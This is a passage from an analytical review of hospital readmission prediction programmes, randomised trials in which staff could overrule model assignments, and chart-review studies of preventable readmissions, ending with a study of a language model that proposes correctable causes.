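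This is good evidence that the team meetings corrected some low scores, but weaker evidence that low scorers were safe, because the audit checked for discrepancies between two versions of the same screen. Ms Cole, who was sleeping in her car, would score 0 on both and would not count as a discrepancy. Grafton and colleagues do not report readmissions or ask patients how they managed at home, so a low scorer who went without help and never mentioned it would have looked like a success.

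### Kaiser Permanente's Transitions Program

Kaiser Permanente Northern California ran a much larger evaluation. Before 2016, its 21 hospitals had different ways of choosing patients for extra help, such as a pharmacist's review or a pre-booked follow-up appointment. The Transitions Program standardised the choice. At six each morning, a model estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned readmission or death within 30 days of discharge. It uses five factors: laboratory signs of acute illness at admission, long-term illness, length of stay, admissions in the previous 30 days, and whether the patient is to receive full resuscitation.

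Patients with a risk of at least 25% on the day they leave enter the programme as medium-risk, and those with at least 45% as high-risk. Kaiser, like Duke, chose its cutoffs according to the staff available. Kaiser Permanente's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients* describes how nurses and social workers read the patient's record, phone the patient, and call again once or twice a week as needed for 30 days. They check that the patient understands the medicines and follow-up visits, and ask about problems with housing, family or money.

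Marafino, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, analysed 1,539,285 hospital stays from June 2010 to December 2018. Patients became sicker over those years, and the readmission rate rose from 12.1% to 13.3%, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have hidden a real benefit. The researchers used two methods to account for such trends.

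The difference-in-differences analysis took the change among patients at 25% risk or above and subtracted the change among patients below 25%, who got usual care at the same hospitals. The hospitals joined at different times between January 2016 and May 2017, so no single event could have coincided with every launch. The analysis also adjusted for the year of discharge and how ill the patients were.

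After the programme began, medium- and high-risk patients had 9% lower odds of readmission than expected. Marafino and colleagues put the fall at 2.5 percentage points, from 26.9%, or one readmission prevented for every 40 patients assigned to the programme. This estimate may be slightly too high, because cutting the odds by 9% from a starting rate of 26.9% lowers the rate by only about 1.8 points.

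The method assumes that, without the programme, readmissions would have followed parallel trends in sicker and healthier patients. A new heart failure clinic, for instance, might help only the sicker group and make the programme look more effective than it was. Medium- and high-risk patients' hospital stays shortened by 12.1 hours relative to those of low-risk patients, before any follow-up call could have taken place, which suggests that more than the phone calls changed. Doctors may have discharged these patients sooner because they knew someone would phone, or other changes may have affected their care.

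**Regression discontinuity** compares patients just above the 25% cutoff with those just below it during the same period, so changes over the years cannot explain a difference between them. A patient at 25.1% is about as ill as one at 24.9%, but only the first is assigned to the programme. Readmissions were 2.7 points lower just above the cutoff, which is the best evidence from any of these hospitals that the extra help itself prevented readmissions. This result applies only to patients with a risk near 25%.

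Marafino and colleagues also found no change in 30-day mortality in their difference-in-differences analysis (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.04). Near the 25% cutoff, mortality was 0.7 percentage points lower, but the interval ran from a fall of 1.4 points to almost no change. When the researchers allowed for who had actually enrolled, the interval included both a fall of 3.1 points and a rise of 0.9. The reduction in readmissions probably did not come with more deaths, but there is little evidence that the programme saved lives.

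Case managers tried up to three times to reach each patient. Between July 2017 and December 2018, they enrolled only 35.7% of those the score had assigned to them. If the calls alone caused the overall fall of 2.5 percentage points, readmissions among enrolled patients must have fallen by about 7 points (2.5 ÷ 0.357). That is about a quarter of those patients' risk, which seems a lot for roughly six contacts. The researchers estimated a fall of 3.8 points for enrolled patients near the cutoff. Kaiser introduced a more consistent discharge process along with the calls, and some of the benefit may have come from that process, which could also have helped patients who never answered the phone.

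Staff could override the score by adding low-risk patients to the programme, for example because a patient was homeless. They added 2,924 of 221,400 low-risk patients (1.3%), or about seven for every 100 assigned by score. Case managers enrolled 42.9% of the added patients, a higher share than of those assigned by score, possibly because ward staff had told them to expect a call. Marafino and colleagues kept the added patients in the low-risk group in their analysis, so the results do not show whether adding them helped.

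High-risk patients seemed to benefit least. Their odds of readmission were 3% lower after the programme began, a difference that could be due to chance. Kaiser had planned to phone them more often than medium-risk patients, but high-risk patients averaged 5.8 contacts and medium-risk patients 5.6. Comparing patients just above and below the 45% cutoff therefore provides almost no evidence about whether more calls would help. Still, based on the overall result for high-risk patients, Marafino and colleagues suggested choosing patients by predicted benefit instead of risk alone. Kaiser later tested an expansion of the programme in a randomised trial.

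### Smaller programmes in Wisconsin and Houston

Mayo Clinic's hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, tried a commercial prediction tool for six months starting in November 2018. Every morning the tool produced a report on each high-risk patient that listed the reasons for the risk and recommended steps such as physical therapy or a pain management plan. Staff put a purple dot beside the patient's name on the ward whiteboard and discussed the recommendations at a daily meeting. Discharge planners also contacted doctors about the recommendations.

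La Crosse's readmission rate was 8.1% during the pilot, compared with 11.4% in the same months a year earlier. At three similar Mayo hospitals without the tool, the rate fell from 9.3% to 8.8%. Subtracting that change leaves a fall of 2.8 percentage points at La Crosse. The comparison makes a regional trend an unlikely explanation, but regression to the mean is still possible. La Crosse started with a much higher rate than the other hospitals and ended slightly below them, which could have happened without the tool if the previous winter had been unusually bad. The Mayo team also could not rule out the effect of other improvement projects.

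The team attributed the improvement to high-risk patients, whose readmission rate fell from 43% to 34%, but the published figures are inconsistent. The tool rated 611 of 2,460 hospital stays as high-risk during the pilot, and 34% of 611 is about 208 readmissions. The hospital's overall rate of 8.1% implies only 199 readmissions across all 2,460 stays. Adding the low-risk patients, 6.1% of whom returned, would bring the overall rate to about 13%, higher than before the pilot. The figures may come from different sets of stays, so it is hard to know how much the readmission rate fell for high-risk patients.

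Staff complained that the tool gave much the same recommendations for very different patients. The Mayo team thought it had helped mainly by picking out patients at risk and prompting staff to talk about them. This is plausible, but a daily discussion of any group of patients might also help, and the pilot could not separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of how the tool selected patients.

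Houston Methodist, a group of eight hospitals in Texas, made a score part of a larger package of care for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission*, describe a phone app that predicts readmission on the first day of a patient's stay. It uses recent admissions, the number of medicines, insurance and the Rothman Index, a commercial measure of how ill a patient is. If the app rated a patient high-risk, staff could arrange a lung specialist, medicine reviews, training from a pharmacist and respiratory therapist, an early clinic visit and home care. A committee reviewed the inpatients every week, and after discharge an automated phone service asked patients about their needs.

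| Patients | 2015 to 2016 | January 2017 to July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, readmission rate | 15.2% | 7.9% |
| Low-risk, readmission rate | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| All, readmission rate | 8.6% (73 of 847) | 6.2% (111 of 1,778) |

The overall readmission rate fell by 28%, or 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 4.6 points. Unlike the 48% fall among high-risk patients, which the Houston team emphasises, this result does not depend on how the app divided the patients. If the group rates are averages across patients, the high-risk group must have grown from about 42% of admissions to 61%. It then probably included more people who were only moderately ill, and its readmission rate would have fallen even without extra help.

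The Houston study had no comparison hospitals, so even the smaller fall could come from a trend. The later period covered three and a half years and included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals. Readmissions had been rising slightly in 2015 and 2016 and began to fall in 2017, when the care package started. This timing suggests that the package helped, but the rate may have returned to its usual level after two unusually bad years. If the package did work, the lung specialist or the early clinic visit may have mattered more than the app.

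### Why the score's own effect remains unknown

The difficulty is clearest in Kaiser's comparison at the 25% cutoff, which tests the help that patients receive for crossing the cutoff and could give a good result even with a useless score. Suppose the hospitals had given every patient a random number from 1 to 100 and phoned everyone with 75 or more. Patients with 74 and 75 would be equally ill on average, but only those with 75 would get calls. If the calls worked, there would be fewer readmissions just above the cutoff, even though the random numbers contained no information about the patients.

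The difference-in-differences analysis does not solve this problem either, because Kaiser introduced the score, the calls and a standard discharge process together. Vincent Liu, one of the study's authors, said that "simply having a predictive model does not necessarily result in improved outcomes". To measure what the score added, Kaiser would have needed to have ward staff at other hospitals choose the same number of patients for the same calls. If both groups had done equally well, the score might still have saved staff time, but it would not have prevented more readmissions than the staff's own judgement.

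DIRECT came closest to such a comparison. Clinicians referred about the same share of patients with and without its advice, so a large increase in referrals cannot explain the fall in readmissions. A better choice of patients, the different months, or a change in the type of care patients received could explain it. Faulkner's results also depended on human corrections, since case managers read low scorers' charts and could assess any patient whose case raised concern at a team meeting. Those results would not show whether low scorers were safe at a hospital that adopted the screen without those checks.

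## Randomised trials in which staff could overrule the model

Kaiser's before-and-after study suggested that the Transitions Program helped the highest-risk patients least. Its researchers then built a second score that ranks patients by predicted benefit, and in 2022 they ran a randomised trial of the programme among patients below the 25% cutoff. With random assignment, a secular trend or regression to the mean affects both groups alike. But case managers could overrule the assignment, which makes the result harder to interpret.

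### How risk and benefit can differ

Mrs Ellis, a fifth fictional patient, is 67 and going home with insulin for the first time. Suppose 14% of patients like her return within 30 days if nobody follows them up, and 9% return if a case manager phones every week and catches dosing mistakes early. Mr Boyd's risk is much higher, but a heart failure nurse already phones him, so the programme's calls would do little to lower it.

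| | Risk without the programme | Risk with the programme | Predicted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Boyd | 30% | 29% | 1 point |
| Mrs Ellis | 14% | 9% | 5 points |

A risk score ranks Mr Boyd above Mrs Ellis, even though a case manager with 100 places would prevent five readmissions by filling them with patients like her and only one by filling them with patients like him.

Ranking patients by risk can work. If the calls cut everyone's risk by a tenth, Mr Boyd's would fall by 3 points and Mrs Ellis's by 1.4, so the risk score would rank them correctly. A benefit score is only worth building if the relative effect varies a lot between patients.

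Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, argued that the programme's benefit varies between patients, and that the riskiest may gain less than others. According to Kaiser's summary of that work, Marafino and Schuler estimated that the programme was preventing 1,246 readmissions a year, one for every 33 patients treated. Choosing patients by predicted benefit could prevent as many as 4,458, or one for every 23.

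Those figures imply that about 41,000 patients a year would be treated under the old policy and 103,000 under the new one. At the old rate of one readmission prevented for every 33 patients treated, treating 103,000 would prevent about 3,100 readmissions. More than half of the projected gain therefore comes from treating more people, and the rest from choosing them better.

### Two models and a subtraction

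Kaiser calculated predicted benefit with a method called a T-learner. The T stands for "two", because the method uses two models:

1. Fit one model to the records of patients who did not have the programme, to predict readmission without it.
2. Fit another model, with the same variables, to the records of patients who did.
3. Enter a new patient's data into both models and subtract.

predicted benefit = predicted risk without the programme − predicted risk with the programme

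Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*, describe how Kaiser applied this. They used logistic regression for both models, with the variables from the existing risk score, and trained them on records from about 300 days on either side of the programme's launch at each hospital. A longer period would have included more patients, but also more unrelated changes in care.

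Nobody can check the subtraction against a single patient's outcome, as they can with an ordinary risk score, because no patient goes home both with and without the programme. The subtraction also combines the errors in the two predictions. If each is typically off by 2 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by about 2.8 points (√(2² + 2²)), which is more than half of Mrs Ellis's predicted benefit. Some patients will then rank at the top of the list only because errors inflated their predicted benefit.

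Kaiser's training data was also limited because few patients below the 25% cutoff had received the calls during the original launch, and these were the patients for whom the researchers wanted to predict benefit. The predictions probably relied on what had happened to sicker patients, or on other changes that came in with the programme.

### What Kaiser's trial found

The trial ran at 19 hospitals from May to December 2022. Patients qualified if their predicted risk was below 25% and their predicted benefit was above a threshold. Kaiser set the threshold for each hospital according to how many patients its staff could phone. At discharge, the record system randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to the programme, which gave them the same month of follow-up that high-risk patients received.

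The main analysis covers 9,959 patients, half of them with a predicted risk of about 13% or less. Of the 4,902 in the programme group, 378 (7.7%) had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 415 of the 5,057 in usual care (8.2%). The risk ratio, the programme group's rate divided by the usual-care rate, was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07). One patient in the programme group and three in usual care died, too few to compare.

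The difference amounts to one readmission prevented for every 200 patients assigned. Marafino and colleagues correctly point out that this estimate is similar in size to the earlier result for sicker patients. But the interval runs from about 1.6 percentage points fewer readmissions to 0.6 points more, so the programme may have helped this less sick group modestly or not at all.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect a 10% relative reduction. Its planners wanted an 80% chance of detecting one and calculated that they needed about 9,000 patients. By the standard formula, 9,000 is enough only if about 25% of patients in usual care return, which is close to the rate among the sicker patients in Kaiser's earlier study. At a rate of 8.2%, the trial would have needed more than 33,000 patients. With 9,959, it would have had about a one in three chance of detecting such a reduction, even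 if every patient had received the assigned care.

A larger trial of the same design would still not have shown whether the T-learner chose patients well. Like Kaiser's earlier comparison at the 25% cutoff, the trial tested calls against no calls. It included only patients with a high predicted benefit, so it could not show whether calls did less for patients with a low predicted benefit, as they should if the score worked.

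### Referrals that case managers closed

Case managers could overrule the random assignment by enrolling a patient from the usual-care group, which happened in only four discharges, or by closing the referral of a patient in the programme group, so that nobody offered the calls. Patients could also decline the calls. Marafino and colleagues describe the resulting crossover, meaning patients who did not get the care they were assigned, as relatively high.

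The case managers typed in their reasons for closing referrals. Two common reasons were that the patient already had home health orders, which made the calls redundant, and that the patient was actively abusing alcohol, which excluded them from the programme. More generally, case managers closed referrals when another service duplicated the programme or better suited a patient's specialised needs.

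Marafino and colleagues suggest that the closures may reflect "soft" algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They note that this explanation requires case managers to have known that an algorithm was making the recommendation.

The recorded reasons suggest a more ordinary explanation. A case manager who sees that a nurse will visit twice a week knows something directly relevant to how much the patient would benefit, which neither of Kaiser's two models used. Mr Boyd's case manager made the same kind of decision when she took him off her list. The alcohol closures were different because they applied a programme rule. A closure could follow that rule correctly and still leave a patient who drinks heavily without any follow-up.

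These results do not show whether the closures were right. Patients in usual care had no referrals to close, so the trial has no matching group of patients whom a case manager would have removed. Judging a particular closure would require reviewing that patient's chart.

The paper's table of patients' characteristics lists referral closures for 169 of the 4,902 patients in the programme group (3.4%) and for 210 patients in usual care. These closures date from contact with the programme before the trial, which is why the usual-care group also has them, so the 3.4% is not the override rate.

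**Crossover shrinks the measured effect.** Suppose that the calls cut readmissions from 8.2% to 7.4% among patients who enrol, but 40% of those assigned to the programme never enrol. The programme group's overall rate would then be 7.7%. The measured effect would be 40% smaller, and detecting it would take nearly three times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.6² ≈ 2.8). The 40% is invented, but overrides can hide a benefit in this way even if every one of them is sensible.

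The diluted figure is still the useful one for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the whole arrangement. Its staff will also close some referrals and some of its patients will decline the calls, so it should expect the effect of referral rather than of the calls themselves.

People who accept weekly phone calls may differ from people who don't, so researchers cannot estimate the effect of the calls just by comparing enrolled patients with usual care. Marafino and colleagues used what they call the distillation method. They built a model of who in the programme group failed to enrol, applied it to both groups, and removed everyone who seemed unlikely to enrol. Among the 73% of each group who remained, the rates were 7.3% with the programme and 7.7% without, a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.81 to 1.11).

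The risk ratio barely changed in this analysis, whereas it should have moved further below 1 if crossover had obscured a large benefit. This is weak evidence because the interval is wide and the model of enrolment was presumably imperfect, but it does not support the idea that the trial would have succeeded without overrides.

### Patients whom staff chose before the trial

From May 2021, a year before the trial, case managers at Kaiser could select low-risk patients for the programme themselves. Marafino and colleagues looked back at 46,058 patients from March 2019 to April 2022 who would have met the trial's criteria. Of the 4,113 patients staff had referred, 12.5% returned to hospital or died within 30 days, compared with 9.9% of the other 41,945.

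Patients in the programme had a 26% higher risk, probably because staff referred the patients who worried them rather than because the programme did harm. Adjusting for recorded differences such as age, predicted risk and diagnosis reduced the excess to 15%, which suggests that part of what staff had noticed was in the record. The remaining 15% may reflect things that were not recorded, such as whether a patient could explain what the new tablets were for.

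The comparison cannot show harm, because nobody knows how the referred patients would have done without the calls. Of those patients, 12.5% returned or died, so the programme helped if the rate would otherwise have been 14% and did harm if it would have been 11%. The comparison also doesn't prove that staff were good at spotting risk. Most of the unreferred patients probably went home before May 2021, when case managers were not yet choosing anyone, so differences between the years could account for some of the gap.

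Still, these are the closest thing in Kaiser's data to overrides that add a patient, and they fit the pattern at Parkland among patients whom only the doctor rated high-risk. The trial also shows how misleading the unrandomised comparison was. For the same programme and similar patients, the adjusted risk ratio was 1.15 when staff chose the patients and 0.93 when patients were assigned at random.

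### A fall in readmissions that the programme cannot explain

The paper's most favourable result is a fall in the observed-to-expected ratio. This ratio is the number of readmissions divided by the number a risk model predicts for the same patients, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions were right on average.

| Period | Eligible patients assigned or referred to the programme | Observed-to-expected ratio (95% CI) |
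|---|---|---|
| Before the trial, to April 2022 | 9% | 0.97 (0.94 to 1.00) |
| Trial, May to December 2022 | 49% | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.85) |
| After the trial, to June 2023 | All | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.87) |

Going by the trial's result, the programme explains only roughly a sixth of the drop in the ratio from 0.97 to 0.79. About half of the patients were in the programme group, and their readmission rate was 6% lower, so the programme would have cut readmissions by about 3% overall and brought the ratio down to about 0.94. Even if the true risk ratio were 0.82, the most favourable value in the interval, the programme would explain only about half of the drop. Marafino and colleagues take the drop, and the fact that it lasted, as a sign that choosing patients by benefit may have had a durable effect, but the trial's result makes this unlikely.

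The usual-care group gives more direct evidence that something other than the calls lowered the rate of return or death. Only four of its patients, added by case managers, got the programme, yet 8.3% of the group returned or died, compared with 10.2% of similar patients before the trial.

The period before the trial included the first two years of the pandemic, which changed who came into hospital and why. During the trial, Kaiser also diverted some eligible patients into other specialised programmes, which may have left a healthier group. The published comparison does not separate these possibilities. The ratio stayed about the same when Kaiser then extended the programme to all eligible patients, although it should have fallen further if the programme was causing the fall.

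### Mayo's palliative care trial

At Kaiser, a case manager could veto a referral that the system had already made. In the palliative care service at Mayo Clinic's hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, a specialist had to agree with a flag before any doctor heard about it. A hospital could screen flags for a case manager in the same way.

Wilson, Philpot and colleagues (2021), in *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, set out the procedure before the results were known:

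1. A model scores every inpatient's need for palliative care from 0 to 100. Patients with at least 7 points are eligible.
2. Once each weekday, an operator removes unsuitable patients, such as those due to leave within 24 hours, and emails the top 12 to the palliative care team. The number matches the team's capacity.
3. A member of the team reviews each patient and records whether he or she agrees.
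4. If so, and if the patient's unit is using the tool, the team suggests a referral to the doctors in charge.

The planners expected the model to be right about half of the time, so the reviewer had to check its alerts carefully. Mayo first imagined a general medical expert who would sort alerts of many kinds. Mayo Clinic's *AI and your medical air traffic controller* reports that this proved unworkable and that it was better to send the alerts directly to a palliative care provider. Brian Pickering, the anaesthesiologist who conceived the system, called the person in this position a "human filter".

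The trial ran in twelve nursing units from August 2019 to November 2020. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which all units started with usual care and switched to the decision support tool in a random order. The main results are in Wilson, Ramar and colleagues (2023), *Effect of an artificial intelligence decision support tool on palliative care referral*. Patients in the tool group had palliative care consultations at a rate 44% higher than patients in usual care (confidence interval 11% to 92%). The analysis included 1,717 of the 2,544 randomised patients. Leaving out about a third of them could bias the comparison if the reasons for exclusion differed between the groups.

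This is good evidence that the whole procedure produced more consultations, but as with Kaiser's programme, the model's contribution is unknown. The trial had no group in which specialists worked from a simpler list, such as the patients with the most admissions that year. It also had no group in which the model's flags went straight to the doctors, so it cannot show whether the human check was necessary.

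Mayo's readmission figures need more caution. The odds of readmission were 25% lower at 60 days and 28% lower at 90 days, but Wilson and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. Their protocol listed readmission within 30 days as one of ten secondary outcomes. With that many outcomes, and more than one way to count each, a favourable result could easily occur by chance. Patients who die or enter hospice also return to hospital less often, and a palliative care consultation may lead some patients to choose hospice. Fewer readmissions might then be what the patients wanted, but would not mean they were healthier.

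Becker's Hospital Review reports the results as 25% and 28% reductions in readmissions and omits the word "exploratory". The figures are reductions in odds, which are larger than reductions in rates when the outcome is common. If 40% of patients in usual care returned within 90 days, 28% lower odds would mean a rate of about 32%, a relative fall of 19%. The article also credits the trial with better quality of life, though the protocol included no plan to collect data from patients beyond their ordinary records.

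Mayo then tried a similar system in primary care, described in the protocol *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*. Each week, a specialist reviewed the 40 highest-scoring patients and could "snooze" a patient, which took them off the list temporarily. Specialists accepted only 18% of the cases they reviewed. They rejected many for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. For example, a specialist might snooze a patient whose symptoms were already under control or who had just discussed goals of care.

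The specialists messaged family doctors about 142 patients. This led to 72 orders for a consultation, and 37 patients completed one during the pilot. In a small survey of the doctors, the most common reason for not referring was that the patient was not interested, and only two of the 28 respondents had disagreed with the recommendation. Patients' lack of interest therefore seems to have prevented more referrals after the specialists' review than doctors' disagreement did.

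### Benefit against risk in Medicaid clinics

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, compared two ways of choosing patients for the same help, which neither Kaiser nor Mayo did. Their study was not randomised, and it covered 9,266 Medicaid patients at primary care clinics in Washington State, not patients about to leave hospital. The company Waymark provided the help, which included medicine advice, therapy, and assistance with food and housing.

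All the clinics began by ranking patients by risk. In September 2024 one group kept the same pool, the 30% of patients at highest risk, but switched to ranking them by predicted benefit. Waymark predicted benefit with a causal forest instead of a T-learner. A causal forest repeatedly splits past patients into groups so that the effect of the help differs as much as possible between them. Care managers received a ranked list each month and did not know which method had produced it.

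Only 20.4% of patients overlapped between the top thirds of the risk and benefit rankings. If the rankings were unrelated, the overlap would be a third of the patients in each top group, or a fifth if counted as a share of everyone in either group. So if the benefit score was right, the risk ranking did not help identify the patients with the most to gain. Two doctors reviewed the lists and found that patients ranked high for benefit tended to have newer diagnoses, denied prescriptions or a recent loss of reliable access to food, while those ranked high for risk tended to have several chronic conditions and many past visits.

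Over the next four months, patients at the benefit-ranked clinics had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the expected number of about 188. This would mean changing the order of a call list cut acute care by about half. By contrast, Kaiser's whole programme had lowered the odds of readmission by 9% compared with no programme.

The figures for patients whom care managers actually reached add to the doubt. These patients were 31% of the total and had 208 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months, which accounts for about 64 of the overall reduction of 92. The other 28 would have to come from people who never had a completed contact with the programme. A better ranking could not have helped them, so the clinics probably differed in some other way. Sheth and colleagues also describe the patients as adults, but an average age of 31.9 with a standard deviation of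 18.9 is hard to reconcile with a group in which nobody is under 18 and few are over 65.

Waymark and the clinics' owner, Providence, chose which clinics would switch based on readiness and whether they had enough past outreach data. Clinics with better records may also have been improving faster. Sheth and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the result if it were associated with both the choice of clinic and the outcome by a ratio of 1.5. They consider that substantial, but clinics could plausibly differ by that much. Some evidence does support the result. The two groups had nearly identical rates beforehand, and lower-risk patients at the same clinics, who were not eligible for outreach, showed no similar change.

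All but one of the authors work for and hold stock options in Waymark, which earns its money from savings on emergency visits and hospital stays. They disclose this. They have published the algorithm's code but not the patient data, so an outside team could run the method on its own patients but could not recheck this result.

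## Chart reviews of errors and accounts of how staff used or overrode advice

In chart reviews, clinicians read the records of patients who returned to hospital and judge whether better care would have prevented the readmission. These reviews examine details of individual cases that trials such as Kaiser's leave out. Surveys, interviews and computer logs add some evidence about what staff do with the scores.

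### How reviewers decide that a readmission was preventable

The much-cited estimate that about 27% of readmissions are preventable comes from *Preventability and Causes of Readmissions in a National Cohort of General Medicine* (Auerbach, Kripalani and colleagues, 2016). The researchers recruited 1,000 general medicine patients who had been readmitted within 30 days at 12 American academic hospitals. Research assistants interviewed each patient and extracted facts from the record, and doctors who had treated the patient answered a survey about what had gone wrong. Two physicians then read the file and agreed on a preventability rating from 1 to 6. They counted a readmission as preventable if they rated it 4 or higher, with 4 meaning slightly more likely than not, and 269 patients met that threshold.

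The physicians compared each patient's care with the care an "ideal health system" would provide. They were to call a readmission preventable if the patient returned because no clinic had a free appointment, even if no hospital in the area could have found one. This standard is useful for finding improvements, but it includes failures that no ward team could have fixed.

The reviewers thought that efforts during the first stay could have prevented 140 of the 269 readmissions, or 14% of the whole sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 discharges and 110 readmissions, about 30 would be preventable by this standard, 15 of them through efforts before the patient left. Even choosing the right tier for every patient could prevent only some of those 15, plus any of the others that a follow-up call might prevent.

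Other reviews give very different figures. *Modern Perspectives on 30-Day Hospital Readmission Reviews* found 28% of readmissions preventable but cites estimates from 5% to 79%. Kneepkens, Brouwers and colleagues (2019), in *How do studies assess the preventability of readmissions?*, examined 48 studies and found their methods so varied that their preventability rates are hard to compare.

The standard that reviewers apply explains part of the spread. *Clinical characteristics and risk factors of preventable hospital readmissions within 30 days* counted a readmission as preventable only if the earlier care had caused it and the hospital itself could have prevented it. A junior doctor and a junior pharmacist each scored the cases on both criteria, and several departments then met to discuss those that either reviewer had judged preventable. In *Preventability of unplanned readmissions within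 30 days of discharge*, which seems to have used the same procedure, reviewers judged 56 of 430 readmissions (13%) preventable, half of Auerbach's share.

Medicare's penalties count every unplanned return, but physicians in an Ontario study judged 104 of 649 urgent readmissions (16%) avoidable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital readmission rates not accurate measure of care quality*. The readmissions, studied by van Walraven and colleagues, apparently came from the same 4,812 patients whose records were used to develop LACE. Readmission rates ranged from 7.5% to 22.5% between hospitals, but hospitals with higher rates did not have a larger share of avoidable readmissions. The study had only about nine avoidable readmissions per hospital, so it could easily have missed real differences.

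### How often reviewers agree

In *Avoidable readmission in Hong Kong*, pairs of reviewers assessed 603 readmissions to 14 public hospitals. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pairs had to discuss 178 cases (30%) and then agreed on all of them, though one reviewer may simply have given way.

In *Incidence of Avoidable 30-Day Readmissions Following Hospitalization for Community-Acquired Pneumonia in France*, four reviewers from a group of nine independently judged whether each of 108 unplanned readmissions was avoidable. They did not discuss the cases, so their disagreements are easier to see. All four agreed on only 51 readmissions (47.2%), and they judged 50 of those unavoidable.

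The French researchers had no correct answers to check the reviewers against, so they used a latent class model to estimate, from the pattern of agreement among reviewers, how likely each readmission was to be avoidable and how accurate each reviewer was. Fifteen readmissions (13.9%) had an estimated probability of being avoidable above 50%.

Estimated accuracy varied widely between reviewers. One epidemiologist recognised 78% of the avoidable readmissions but only 49% of the unavoidable ones, while another recognised 20% and 94%. If 14% of readmissions are truly avoidable, the first would label about 55% of all readmissions avoidable and the second about 8%. Much of the published range could therefore come from the choice of reviewers, even if hospitals were equally good.

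What reviewers know about a case may also influence their judgments. Graham, Auerbach and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Preventability of Early Versus Late Hospital Readmissions in a National Cohort* that early readmissions were more often preventable than late ones, but their reviewers knew how soon each patient had returned. In a smaller, blinded review, *Preventability of early vs. late readmissions in an academic medical center*, reviewers judged 20% of 60 readmissions in the first week preventable, compared with 10% of 60 later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

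In all of these reviews, the reviewers knew that the patient had come back to the hospital. A missing home visit looks like a mistake once the patient is back in the emergency department, and nobody reviews the charts of patients who also went without a home visit but did well.

### Failures that a better tier could have prevented

Auerbach and colleagues also recorded what went wrong before each readmission. They did not ask about planning tiers, so the last column of this table is an inference from what case managers and follow-up services do.

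| Failure | In preventable readmissions | In other readmissions | Could a higher tier have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms other than pain poorly treated | 20.8% | 6.4% | Seldom |
| Patient left too soon | 19.3% | 4.0% | Sometimes, if a case manager objected |
| Patient did not know whom to contact, or when to seek emergency care | 18.6% | 5.7% | Yes |
| Patient needed more or different home services | 17.8% | 7.8% | Yes |
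| Follow-up appointment too late | 16.0% | 5.7% | Yes, if a clinic had room |
| Poor monitoring for side effects or missed medicines | 14.9% | 4.4% | Sometimes, through follow-up calls |
| Doubtful decision to admit from the emergency department | 12.6% | 2.6% | Seldom |

Some patients had several of these failures, so the percentages cannot be added together. The same physicians judged both the failures and whether the readmission was preventable. This probably makes the link between the two look stronger, because a reviewer who has decided that a patient left too soon is likely to judge the readmission preventable.

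The home-services row corresponds to 48 preventable readmissions and 57 others. In more than half of the cases where the plan lacked a needed service, reviewers thought the patient would probably have returned anyway. If Mr Dunn came back with another infection, a reviewer could note that nobody had been at home to sort his pills and still conclude that such help would not have prevented the readmission.

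Moving a patient to a higher tier would not correct a wrong dose unless that tier included someone to check the prescription, as Duke's pharmacists do. In *Medication-Related Hospital Readmissions Within 30 Days of Discharge*, medicines played a part in 181 of 1,111 readmissions (16%), and reviewers thought 72 of these (about 6% of all readmissions) were potentially preventable. Each change to a patient's medicines during the first stay raised the odds of such a readmission by 14%. The number of changes might therefore be a better trigger for a pharmacist consult than a general readmission score.

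In the review of 430 readmissions, the most common causes of the preventable ones were problems with diagnosis (30%), medicines (27%) and medical management (27%). If each had one main cause, only about nine preventable readmissions had other causes, including poor discharge planning. Poor planning could explain a larger share in *Modern Perspectives*, where the leading causes of preventable readmissions included late follow-up appointments and missing palliative care consultations. Medical management still accounted for 26% of the preventable readmissions in that paper, and getting or checking medicines for 13%.

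These reviews probably understate the value of a better tier because they start with readmitted patients. They leave out people like Ms Cole and Mr Dunn, who may need help without ever being readmitted.

### A language model that looks for correctable causes

Chart review is slow. Staff at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital once spent about 100 hours reviewing 25 patients' charts to find out why people with heart failure kept returning. Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, gave a similar task to a language model. The model read notes from the first stay, later clinic visits and the readmission, and listed factors that the hospital might have been able to change. It also rated its confidence in each factor and cited passages for and against it. Clinicians helped revise the model's instructions over several rounds,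 then judged its results on charts that hadn't been used for the revisions.

The clinicians gave 290 ratings on a five-point scale to factors from 44 readmissions, and 71.0% of these ratings were within one point of the model's. This is a lenient test, because two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs). For the 20 factors that all five clinicians rated, the model was within one point of a clinician 65.0% of the time, and two clinicians were within one point of each other 72.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

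The clinicians saw the model's reasoning and evidence before giving their own rating, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also rated only the factors the model had found, so the study did not measure how many the model missed. Vossler and colleagues encouraged them to report missed factors, but nobody did, apparently for lack of time.

The team then ran the system on 500 readmissions and found at least one factor in 484 (97%). This is consistent with the estimate that 27% of readmissions are preventable, because a chart can show something the hospital should have done better even if doing it would not have prevented the readmission. Vossler and colleagues present the factors as ideas to test and say that the system cannot show what caused a readmission.

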